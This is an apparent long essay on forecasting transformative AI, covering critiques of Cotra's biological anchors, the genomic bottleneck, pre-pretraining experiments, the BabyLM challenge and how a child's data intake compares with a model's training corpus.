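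Training data could also mix horizons, and the average horizon would then depend heavily on the mixture. If 1% of samples had to last a year, the average would be nearly four days. Cotra tried a model in which some share of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of what remains goes to the next one up, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

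The blogger Scott Alexander returned to the question in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He cites measurements by the research group METR showing that AI systems could by then complete tasks that take people hours and were approaching tasks that take a full day. He concludes that these results rule out the short-horizon anchor, because systems that could handle tasks of a few seconds had not been transformative.

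This seems to mix up two quantities. METR measures the length of task a finished model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is the length of the samples a model trains on. Most language model training still has a horizon of about a second. If the resulting models can complete tasks lasting hours, that suggests short-horizon training carries over to long tasks, and the short-horizon anchor depends on this. It doesn't show that the same will hold for tasks lasting months.

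The scaling rule is also uncertain. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* notes that published measurements of the exponent disagree widely, and that the most careful one for language, from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, gave 1 rather than 0.8. A thousandfold increase in parameters requires about 250 times as many samples if the exponent is 0.8, and 1,000 times as many if it is 1. The post questions using horizon length in forecasts at all, because even world-class teams have apparently got these measurements wrong.

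### The lifetime anchor and current training runs

The lifetime anchor, which puts a brain's computation at 10²⁴ FLOP, is the only one low enough to compare with actual training runs. Training took about 20 times that amount for GPT-4 and about 500 times for Grok 4.

Cotra expected training to need more than 10²⁴ FLOP. She set the median for this anchor a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷, partly because AI systems already needed far more experience than people do. By her count, GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes of reading, and DeepMind's AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft. Babies may also start with inherited expectations about faces, language and physical objects, which a model would have to acquire. She then raised the median again, to 10²⁸, reasoning that if a cheap training run could produce a transformative model, some company would already have done it.

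Grok 4's training used less than 10²⁸ FLOP, but Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms, and later algorithms get more from each FLOP. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the rate Alexander reports, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ten times Cotra's median for this anchor. No model has yet had an effect like that of the Industrial Revolution, and none learns lasting new skills from as little experience as a person needs. This doesn't completely refute the anchor, because Cotra's range had a long upper tail, but it's strong evidence against the idea that training methods are about as efficient as human learning.

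It is much weaker evidence that a lifetime's computation is too little to produce a human-like learner, because nobody has used that computation the way a brain does. At a reading speed of three tokens a second, DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, roughly 1/3,000 as many as a brain. A person would need about 11,000 lifetimes to read its training text. Developers are therefore training a much smaller network than a child's brain on far more experience than a child gets.

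Cotra's scaling rule implies that children should not be able to learn from as little experience as they get. A network with as many parameters as a brain has synapses should need hundreds of trillions of samples, but a person lives through only about a billion seconds by age 32, or at most one second for every 100,000 synapses. Either the brain learns much more from each second than the rule assumes, or much of its wiring doesn't have to be learned. Comparing amounts of computation doesn't show which explanation is right.

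Cotra did describe how the lifetime anchor could prove correct. A model using 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, trained with a horizon of one to ten seconds, would have to be enough. She thought this unlikely because it would mean that engineers had found much more efficient designs than evolution had. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is within that size range, and its pretraining horizon is even shorter. Developers have in effect pursued the route she considered improbable, and their models can do much more than her comparison with insect and mouse brains would suggest.

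### Growth was faster than the forecast assumed

Alexander's main finding is about the second half of the forecast, where Cotra assumed that effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. The measured factor was 10.7, with 3.6 coming from more computation and 3.0 from better algorithms. (The two 3.6 figures match by coincidence.) Cotra had expected algorithms to contribute a factor of only about 1.3 a year. The measured growth factor was therefore about three times what she assumed, with algorithms accounting for a factor of 2.3 and everything else for a factor of 1.3.

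Alexander took these numbers from a 2025 review by John Crox, who had used Epoch AI's data to check a different model, Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's forecast. Alexander thinks most of the criticisms apply to both. The 3.6 for Cotra is higher than the 2.5 that follows from her assumptions for the years after 2025, probably because she expected a burst of spending before then. Epoch's estimate that training computation for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year is also higher than the measured 3.6 in Crox's comparison. The size of the error is therefore uncertain, but Cotra's figure is too low in every version of the comparison.

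Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that the amount halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she expected progress to be harder on a transformative model than on a narrow benchmark. Even at the original rate, algorithms would have improved by a factor of only 1.7 a year. The choice of task was a bigger problem because, according to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one.

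A rough calculation shows how much the assumed growth rate matters. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, so reaching the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ requires growth by a factor of 3 × 10¹¹. Growth of 2.5 times a year would take 29 years to reach the anchor, in 2049, which is close to Cotra's median. Growth of 3.6 times a year would reach it in 2041, and growth of 10.7 times a year in 2031. When Crox put the measured growth into Davidson's model, the date similarly moved from 2043 to 2030.

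Some critics had noticed the weak point early. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist remarked that Cotra had, by her own account, spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and that her forecast for it rested on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that the whole forecast was overconfident because she had treated very uncertain growth rates as fixed numbers.

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion, not to events. Alexander guesses that her estimate is even earlier now, but he gives no figure.

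Alexander sees the episode as partly a success, since correcting one or two inputs would have produced a date that looks reasonable in 2026. That seems too generous to the anchors. The record from 2020 to 2026 tests the forecast's assumptions about growth in effective computation, but it is a much weaker test of whether 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is the right target, and a date of 2030 is no more reliable than that target. Alexander reports that the average barely changes if one keeps only the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, but this only shows that the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out.

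### Whether a brain's computation says anything about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He wrote it as a series of imaginary dialogues, beginning with one set in 1988 between himself and Hans Moravec. Moravec had estimated from the retina that a brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, and had projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. They did so in 2008, and no human-level AI followed. (Moravec's book was less definite than the dialogue suggests. He also expected the same power to reach a $1,000 personal computer only by 2030.)

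Yudkowsky argues that when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at a given level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate the available computing power, but nobody knew how much it would take at a given level of knowledge, and the date can't be predicted from the other two alone.

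Yudkowsky argues that the brain's computation doesn't establish how much general intelligence requires, because a different algorithm on different hardware could need far less. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel what a chip could do in a long, fast sequence. A chip can also imitate parallel work step by step, while a parallel machine generally can't speed up work that has to be done in sequence. Yudkowsky adds that brains use about half a million times the physical minimum of energy for their computation, and he doubts that evolution made their software any more efficient. One of his characters suggests the opposite, that general intelligence might require simulating every neurotransmitter. Yudkowsky finds this absurd but admits he can't easily show why to someone who takes it seriously.

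In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a point from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that supports Yudkowsky. Cotra estimated how much worse machine learning was than the brain partly by comparing other technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. Schneider-Joseph observed that these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. If so, that part of the estimate contains almost no information about the state of AI in 2020.

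Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation that commissioned the report, defended it. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he says that most of the critique attacks assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make about how transformative AI will be developed and how the estimates relate to an overall forecast. In another post, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argues that training one enormous model by trial and error is a crude method, so if it would work by some date, cleverer methods should only bring that date forward.

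Treating the forecast as an upper bound is a fair answer to the claim that brains are irrelevant, but it has two problems. First, the bound holds only if a brain-sized network trained by 2020 methods really would become transformative, and Cotra bases that assumption on a scaling rule extrapolated far beyond the models it came from. Second, an upper bound alone doesn't justify reporting a median. Yudkowsky objected that such a bound is of very little use for predicting when AGI will arrive, and that seems right.

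### Whether reasoning models were the shift Yudkowsky meant

Yudkowsky also predicted that new methods would make the calculation obsolete before the forecast date arrived. People dispute whether this has happened. The main candidate for such a method is the reasoning model, which developers began releasing in 2024. It writes out a long chain of working before it answers, so it uses much more computation on each question after training.

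Alexander doesn't think this counts. He says the scaling laws have mostly held, and that reasoning models caused a bend in one trend that Cotra wasn't measuring. His opponents reply that the bend is exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind. Earlier GPT generations each took roughly 100 times the training computation of the one before. GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much as GPT-4, but abilities kept improving, and a forecast that ties ability to training computation would miss that improvement. Defenders of the report answer that the gain can't be repeated for long, because very long chains of reasoning eventually cost more than hiring a person.

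The two sides disagree partly about what would count as a shift. Suppose a reasoning model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP matches an ordinary model trained with 10²⁶. Then reasoning reduces the training compute needed by a factor of ten, and Cotra's framework can treat it as algorithmic progress. If no amount of ordinary pretraining would match the reasoning model, there is no such factor and the framework fails. Neither side offers a measurement comparing the two kinds of model in this way. Reasoning models are still pretrained networks with further training on top, so they look more like a large improvement to deep learning than a replacement for it.

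But Yudkowsky's argument for earlier dates didn't depend on a replacement. He thought that either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra expected or researchers would find something better first, and Alexander accepts that this reasoning has held up well. Yudkowsky gave few dates of his own. In an earlier review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander could cite only a half-serious, even-odds bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan.

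## How much evolution can store in a genome

People who think a child inherits much of what a model has to learn often call evolution humanity's pretraining. On this view, a newborn is like a model that has just finished pretraining, and childhood is only the training that follows, which takes less computation. The usual reply is that a child inherits a genome, the full set of DNA in a cell, which is far too small to hold a trained network.

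### Genomes, models and brains in bytes

DNA is written in four chemical letters, so each letter carries two bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, which is 0.75 gigabytes. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which would be the size if each letter took up a byte, as in a text file. Correcting this makes his argument slightly stronger, because he compares the genome with models that take up terabytes. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would take up as much space as about 2,000 genomes.

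Only 1 to 2% of the genome, or 7.5 to 15 megabytes, codes for proteins. Some of the rest is also useful because it controls when and where genes are active. But the useful part also has to specify the liver, the immune system and the rest of the body, so only some of it can be used for the brain.

A small trained network would fit in the human genome. At four bits per parameter, its 0.75 gigabytes would hold 1.5 billion parameters, as many as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The protein-coding part alone would hold 15 to 30 million.

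The human genome is too small to hold a plain list of the brain's connections. Patel counts 100 trillion synapses. A brain has about 86 billion neurons, so it takes about 36 bits to specify which neuron a synapse leads to. The full list would take about 450 terabytes, or 600,000 times the size of the genome, even without the strength of each connection. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the mismatch at six orders of magnitude or more.

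The same calculation gives the opposite result for a simple animal. The nematode species that Cotra used has 302 neurons and about 7,500 synapses. Listing both ends of every synapse takes about 15 kilobytes, and the worm's genome holds about 25 megabytes. A worm could in principle inherit its entire wiring diagram, but a person could do so only if the diagram were extremely repetitive.

### What a compressed wiring plan can do

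In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck and draws a very different lesson from it than Patel does. He argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, not from clever learning algorithms, and that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brain connections. The genome can't list those connections, so it must contain a compressed description that the growing brain unpacks.

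Some behaviour seems to be innate. Newly hatched turtles head for the sea, and human fetuses respond to face-like shapes, according to *Complex computation from developmental priors*.

The more regular something is, the shorter its description can be. A program of a few lines can print the first million digits of π, but there is no such shortcut for a million random digits. A genome can therefore specify a very large network if the connections follow rules. Growing nerve fibres follow rules of a kind, since matching molecules on the cells they meet partly guide them, and one such rule can determine many connections. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) describes a view in which evolution favours compact growth rules, and an animal's own activity and experience refine the network those rules build.

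Researchers have imitated this with a small network that generates the connections of a larger one. In one design, the small network takes labels for two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Connecting every neuron in a layer of 1,000 to every neuron in another layer of 1,000 takes a million connections. Ten binary digits are enough to label each neuron in a layer, so the small network needs 20 inputs, and with 50 internal units it has only about 1,100 parameters. Training adjusts only those parameters, so the large network can only have wiring that a short description can produce.

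*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* puts this kind of compression inside two nested loops. The large network learns in the inner loop, while the outer loop represents evolution and improves the compressed code. The results suggest that the bottleneck keeps the network from fitting accidental details and steers it towards simple circuit patterns that it can reuse when its surroundings change.

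*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) compares generated and directly trained networks on two small tasks: telling whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, and telling whether a stimulus matches one shown earlier. The generated networks did as well as the directly trained ones on both, and their weights were far more compressible.

These experiments support Zador's claim that a compressed code can encode competent behaviour, at least for small tasks. Adult human skills are harder to explain this way. Evolution can't have encoded Python or tax law, because neither existed, so anything people inherit that helps with them must be more general than a circuit for a particular behaviour.

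### Learning rules and innate rewards

Patel accepts that evolution contributed something general. He suggests it found good hyperparameters (the settings engineers choose before training) and good loss functions (the formulas that score a network's errors). Each brain would then do the equivalent of training its parameters during its own lifetime.

All of this could take up very little space in the genome. A learning rule can be a single formula, such as one that strengthens a connection whenever the neurons at both ends are active together, and billions of synapses can follow it. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) is part of a line of research that evolves compact rules like this and uses them to adapt a much larger network.

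The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that the loss functions were evolution's more important discovery. These include innate rewards, such as the pleasure of food or company. If an infant enjoys looking at faces and listening to speech, she will spend thousands of hours on both without anyone labelling any examples. The reward affects which data she collects and gives her feedback within seconds, far sooner than natural selection could. So a short piece of inherited code could give her denser data and a stronger training signal.

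Curiosity is the best-supported example of a drive that engineers can copy easily. When points are rare in a video game, programs learning to play it often explore much better if their designers add a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. That reward takes only a few lines of code. Other drives, such as fear, hunger and social feelings, may be harder to copy. Evolution tuned them over hundreds of millions of years, and engineers might need a long search to find equivalents.

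Rewards also can't explain everything about how people learn. A programmer who learns a new language from one manual has no inborn reward for correct syntax. Innate rewards may have shaped the general abilities she brings to the manual, but they don't explain how she gets so much out of each page. That seems to depend on how she learns and on what she already knows about programming, and better rewards wouldn't necessarily give a current network either one.

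### How fast selection can fill a genome

Space in the genome is useful only if selection can fill it with information. The physicist David MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* has a chapter on why sex exists that analyses how fast this can happen. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good bits. Each generation, the population doubles, and then only the fitter half survives.

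Without sex, a child is a copy of one parent with a few mutations. Once a genome is much better than random, most mutations do harm. A lineage can then tolerate only about one mutation per generation, and selection gains about one bit per generation. With sex, a child takes each bit at random from one of two parents. Some children inherit many more good bits than others, which gives selection far more variation to work with. The gain is then roughly the square root of G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits.

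For a genome of 100 million bits, the calculation runs as follows:

1. If each bit starts out equally likely to be good or bad, an animal has about 50 million good bits, with a typical spread of 5,000.
2. The fitter half of the population averages about 0.8 times that spread above the mean, so selection gains about 4,000 good bits in one generation.
3. The survivors' children mix their parents' bits again, which restores most of the variation, and selection can repeat the gain.

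The gains shrink as fewer bad bits remain, but nearly all 100 million bits would be good after about 25,000 generations, or some 600,000 years at 25 years per generation. Without sex, a population would gain one bit per generation and need more than a billion years to gain the missing 50 million.

Real selection is slower than selection in MacKay's model. Many animals die by accident whatever their genes, and the effect of one gene often depends on others, whereas each bit in the model contributes to fitness separately. Selection also acts on every other organ, so only part of what it achieves goes towards the brain.

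Yudkowsky argued for a much lower limit in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection keeps one child in eight, which provides three bits of information per generation. He also concluded that the meaningful part of the human genome could be at most 25 megabytes, because selection could not remove harmful mutations fast enough to protect more.

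But when he simulated a sexually reproducing population, the program's output didn't match his result. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information that selection can maintain grows with the inverse square of the mutation rate, as it does in MacKay's model. Yudkowsky acknowledged in an addendum that, if this held generally, the entire human genome could be meaningful. At a mutation rate of one in 100 million per letter, the inverse square is 10¹⁶, far more than the genome's 3 billion letters.

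At 25 years per generation, the human line has had about 240,000 generations since it separated from the chimpanzee line six million years ago. Even at the slow rate of one bit per generation, evolution could have stored about 30 kilobytes in that time. That is enough for many learning rules and rewards, but far too little for a trained network of any substantial size.

### Giving a language model a short inheritance

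Some researchers have tried to give language models a compact prior of this kind by adding a brief stage called pre-pretraining, in which a model trains on artificial data before any ordinary text. The program that generates the data can be very short, so it is a reasonable stand-in for what a genome could hold.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on moving patterns. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together, each following the same rule about its neighbours. The grids had 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states. For each sequence, the researchers randomly generated a tiny neural network to serve as the rule and recorded about fifty successive grids as tokens. They discarded sequences that were too regular. The model had to predict the next token, and because every sequence followed a different rule,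 it had to infer the rule from the earlier grids.

After 164 million such tokens, the models trained on web text, mathematics or code. In the main experiments, their final perplexity was 4 to 6% lower than that of models that had skipped the patterns. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. They also reached the other models' final perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. Pre-pretraining on the patterns even worked better than pre-pretraining on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

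Reasoning improved less consistently. The share of school mathematics problems solved within 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%, though the improvement on a broader set of reasoning tasks was larger. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones. This fits the idea that the model had learned something general about inferring rules from context.

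Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, started from linguistics instead. Noam Chomsky proposed that children have an innate device that restricts which grammars they consider. To imitate it, the researchers designed MP-STRUCT, a formal language of sentence structures without words. Its generator combines elements into nested phrases, makes the verb agree with the subject, and moves some phrases to the front, much as English does in questions, leaving a marker where they were.

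A model with a billion parameters was trained on MP-STRUCT for 500 steps and then on web text. On average, it matched the final error of an ordinary 25,000-step run with 29% fewer steps, counting the 500 on MP-STRUCT. In the paper's worked example, it needed 15,755 steps of web text plus the 500, or 35% fewer in total.

All three operations contributed to the gain, since removing any one raised the model's final error. But a simpler language with less linguistics in it, made of several kinds of brackets whose pairs may cross, also saved 29%. MP-STRUCT gave the model a more human-like bias, because text with its word order reversed became harder to learn than normal text, which was not true after training on the brackets. But the model's score on a test of English grammar did not improve.

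These gains are tiny compared with the human advantage. A 29% saving makes training 1.4 times as efficient, and Lee and colleagues' best result was 1.6 times. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text is about 165,000 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood. That ratio is only a rough guide, because a model and an adult don't end up with the same abilities. Closing a gap that large would take about 25 separate 1.6-fold improvements, multiplied together.

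Part of the reported gain may also come from comparison with a poorly tuned model. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of the automata experiments and found a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then changed the starting scale of the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. That alone improved the ordinary model's perplexity by 9.0%, and with the new setting the automata data made no difference. This weakens the case for automata data but doesn't completely refute it, because they didn't search again for the best amount of that data under the new setting.

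Stern and colleagues also tested whether pre-pretraining helps when total compute is fixed. It never did better than using all the compute to train on natural language, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. This matters to developers, but it doesn't measure how much inheritance helps a child, who doesn't have to repeat evolution's search.

The fairer comparison keeps the amount of text fixed and adds the artificial training on top. Here Stern and colleagues found that both the automata and the brackets helped when the model had 50 or 100 million tokens of text, roughly the amount of language a child might learn from. With the best starting settings, the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. Mita and colleagues' full runs used about 0.8 billion, so their savings might also disappear with more text or better settings. A short prior seems to help most when data is scarce,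 presumably because a model with plenty of text can learn the same things from the text.

The models also lost much of what they had learned from the artificial data once language training began. An inherited program may not fade like this, since genes continue to affect how the brain works throughout life. Stern and colleagues prevented the loss by mixing in artificial data throughout training, but this didn't significantly improve the models' predictions of natural language.

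### What a short program could be worth

The human genome is too small to hold anything like the trained weights of a frontier model, which rules out the strongest version of the claim that evolution was pretraining. Inheritance could still contribute a lot, because a short program can have large effects. The embedding scale that Stern and colleagues changed is a single number that takes only a few bits to store, yet changing it improved perplexity more than training on 164 million tokens of automata had. The code that defines a language model and its training procedure is also far smaller than the model it produces.

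Automata and sentence skeletons are early guesses about what a useful prior should contain, so their small gains don't set an upper limit on what evolution might have found in hundreds of millions of years. But nobody has yet written a short program that reduces a language model's need for data a thousandfold. The main reason to think evolution found one is that children seem to need so little data, which is what the program is supposed to explain.

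## A child's words and senses compared with a training corpus

According to published estimates, a language model takes in between about a thousand and a million times as many words as a child. The estimates differ mainly because they cover different language models, and partly because some children hear far more speech than others.

### Counting a child's words

Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) estimated that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech they only overhear. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) multiplies this by twelve years to get 24 to 84 million words by the start of adolescence, then rounds up to 100 million. The estimate comes from children under four, so it may be wrong for older children, and it leaves out reading.

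The psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, gives wider bounds. In his upper estimate, a child hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five and 200 million by age 20. Someone who also reads two or three books a week could reach 400 million. In his lower estimate, a child who grows up around little speech hears 6 million words by age five and 30 million by age 20. Frank points out that even this child can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

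Patel's figure of 200 million comes from assuming that a person hears or reads 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes 210 million words by age 18. Patel calls the words tokens, although 210 million words would be about 280 million tokens. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Training corpora vary even more. DeepMind trained Chinchilla in 2022 on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words. The last row of the table assumes 100 trillion tokens, which is within the range Patel guesses for frontier models.

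| Training text | Avid reader aged 20 (400 million words) | Typical child aged 12, rounded up (100 million) | Adult of 20 who heard little speech (30 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, about 1 trillion words | 2,600 | 10,000 | 35,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 25 trillion words | 62,000 | 250,000 | 830,000 |
| 100 trillion tokens, about 75 trillion words | 190,000 | 750,000 | 2.5 million |

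The ratio varies by a factor of 13 depending on the person chosen and by a factor of about 70 depending on the corpus. Comparing Chinchilla's corpus with a 12-year-old's intake gives a ratio of ten thousand. Patel's "close to a million" would require a corpus of about 200 trillion tokens if the person has taken in 200 million, so it depends on the high end of his guess for frontier models.

Warstadt and colleagues put the gap between a child's words and a training corpus at three or four orders of magnitude. A year after the first version of their report, many of the same researchers put it at five or six in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024), still using a figure of 100 million words for the child.

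These ratios also compare learners with different abilities. Frank adds that researchers tend to give language models hard reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of help. One way to make the comparison fairer is to train a model on only as many words as a child gets and see what it learns.

### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, entrants in the yearly BabyLM contest have trained language models from scratch on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Ten million words is roughly what a child hears in her first two to five years.

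The organisers supply a corpus, though since 2024 entrants have been allowed to build their own. In the first year, just over half of the supplied corpus was transcribed or scripted speech. Film subtitles made up 31% of the corpus. Only 5% was speech addressed to children, because the organisers knew of fewer than 10 million transcribed words of it. They later learned of more, and in 2024 they raised the share of recorded conversations between children and caregivers to 29%.

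The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. In other tests, from the benchmarks GLUE and SuperGLUE, the model must judge, for instance, whether one sentence follows from another. Entrants first fine-tune their models for these tests on labelled examples. When the organisers tried describing the tasks in a prompt instead, their own small models often did no better than chance.

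| Year | Leading entry on 100 million words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ELC-BERT | 85% on BLiMP |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT | 86.1% on BLiMP |
| 2025 | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 on average over a wider set of language tests |
| 2026 | Leader on 6 May, before the contest ended | 80.75% on English BLiMP |

In 2023, ELC-BERT scored higher overall than Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the two were almost level on BLiMP, where ELC-BERT scored 85% and Llama 2 scored 84%. Llama 2 did better on the GLUE tasks, with 84% to ELC-BERT's 78%, even though ELC-BERT was fine-tuned and Llama 2 was given examples only in its prompt.

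ELC-BERT owed its lead to a third test, which checks whether a model relies on grammatical rules or superficial ones. The model trains on sentences that fit both kinds of rule. For example, every sentence with an adjective might also contain the word "the". New sentences that fit only one of the rules then show which one the model learned. On a scale from −1 (always the superficial rule) to 1 (always the grammatical one), ELC-BERT scored 0.47 and Llama 2 scored 0.26. ELC-BERT did better on this test, but that doesn't show it had learned as much as Llama 2.

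The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Its BLiMP score was within 2.5 percentage points of the human score. Trained on only 10 million words, it still scored 81.2%.

These early winners trained on the same text many times, which the rules didn't count as extra data. In 2024, entries that used more computation scored higher, so some of the apparent progress in learning from little data came from using more computation on each word. In 2025, the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through their training text, partly because children don't hear everything dozens or hundreds of times. The link between computation and scores then mostly disappeared in the text-only tracks.

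Results under the new limit also showed how little the field had advanced in a year. The organisers retrained GPT-BERT under the 2025 rules as a baseline. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best version averaged 63.0 on the language tests, compared with 58.4 for the winning entry. With 10 million words, the winning entry beat GPT-BERT, but only by 58.3 to 57.3.

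*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced that GPT-BERT would remain the baseline for a fourth round, which keeps the limit of ten passes and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The 2026 score in the table comes from *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), which also gives the leading scores for Dutch (81.70%) and Chinese (78.60%), each from 50 million words. GPT-BERT set its 2024 record with no limit on passes, so the 2026 English score does not show a decline.

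### What helped the models and what didn't

Many entrants tried curriculum learning, which means giving a model easy text before hard text, but it helped little. The method resembles childhood in that adults often speak to small children in short, simple sentences. One team in 2023 systematically tested a variety of curricula and found few improvements. In 2024, entries that used a curriculum scored 3.6 points lower than those that didn't, after adjusting for other techniques, although that difference could be due to chance.

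In the same analysis, changing what the model had to predict was associated with a gain of 4.5 points, building a better corpus with a gain of 4.8, and changing the network's design with a gain of 3.5. Entries that built linguistic knowledge into the model scored 7.3 points lower. The analysis compared different teams' entries and was not a controlled experiment, so a method could look bad because a weak team chose it.

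A separate Chinese-language contest gives curricula slightly more support. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) lists a compact model trained with a curriculum among the top submissions from 18 teams. This result doesn't show how the same model would have done if trained on the same text in random order.

Frank suggests that children may also learn efficiently because much of the speech they hear comes from conversations they take part in. In 2025, BabyLM let entrants train with feedback from a larger model. In the winning entry, a small model wrote endings to stories, a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity, and the small model learned from the scores by reinforcement learning. It averaged 54.4 on the language tests, barely ahead of the organisers' interactive baseline at 54.1 and well behind GPT-BERT, which trained without feedback from a larger model.

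A program that marks stories is a poor substitute for a parent who notices what a child is looking at and names it, so the result is evidence against this form of feedback but not against conversation in general. It also isn't a clean test of learning from little data, because the Llama teacher had been trained on trillions of tokens.

### Grammar is learnable, but other abilities are missing

The BabyLM contest gives good evidence that 100 million words contain enough information for a general-purpose network to learn most of the English grammar that BLiMP covers. This weakens the argument that children must have an innate device like Chomsky's because they hear too few words to learn grammar from words alone, though it doesn't show how children learn grammar.

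The models have one advantage over children because their text is already separated into words, while a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound. When one team in 2024 converted the text to speech sounds, its models did worse on the standard tests than models that used ordinary tokens.

In 2024, the organisers added a test of world knowledge, which asks a model to choose the more plausible of two texts about everyday matters, such as physical properties or social situations. Most entries scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the best got 58.4%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the corpus may not contain this knowledge, or that existing networks learn the patterns of language more easily than facts about the world.

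A bigger omission is in-context learning, the closest a model with fixed weights comes to learning the way a child learns a board game. In 2025, the BabyLM organisers reconsidered replacing fine-tuning with prompts, but concluded that in-context learning doesn't emerge reliably from so little data. Citing earlier research, Charpentier and colleagues say that the parts of a network responsible for it form only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A BabyLM corpus has about 130 million tokens, or 1.3 billion counting all ten passes.

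The 2024 tests also didn't require a model to write anything. Entries only had to rate sentences or choose labels, so a high score doesn't mean that a model could hold a conversation. Another paper from the 2025 workshop tested whether models detect when a speaker breaks the usual rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

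In 2025, some BabyLM entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, but all of them scored below both that model and people on GLUE. Frontier models have since become far better than Llama, and BabyLM's tests are too easy to measure by how much. With a child's quantity of text, current methods can produce a model that recognises good grammar, but they haven't produced one that can learn an unfamiliar task from an explanation. Most arguments about sample efficiency concern that second ability.

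### LeCun's estimate of what a child sees

Words are only a small part of a child's experience, because she also sees, hears and touches the things people talk about. By the time someone points and says "zebra", she already knows a lot about animals, so she only has to attach a label. A model trained on text alone has to work out what a zebra is from the words around it.

Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, put a number on this in slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard. He calculated how much data reaches a child's brain through her eyes by age four:

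1. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres in total.
2. Each fibre carries about 10 bytes per second.
3. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds.
4. The product is about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 1,150 terabytes.

A large text corpus at the time had about 10 trillion tokens, or 20 terabytes at two bytes per token. By this count, a four-year-old has received more than 50 times as much data as a language model.

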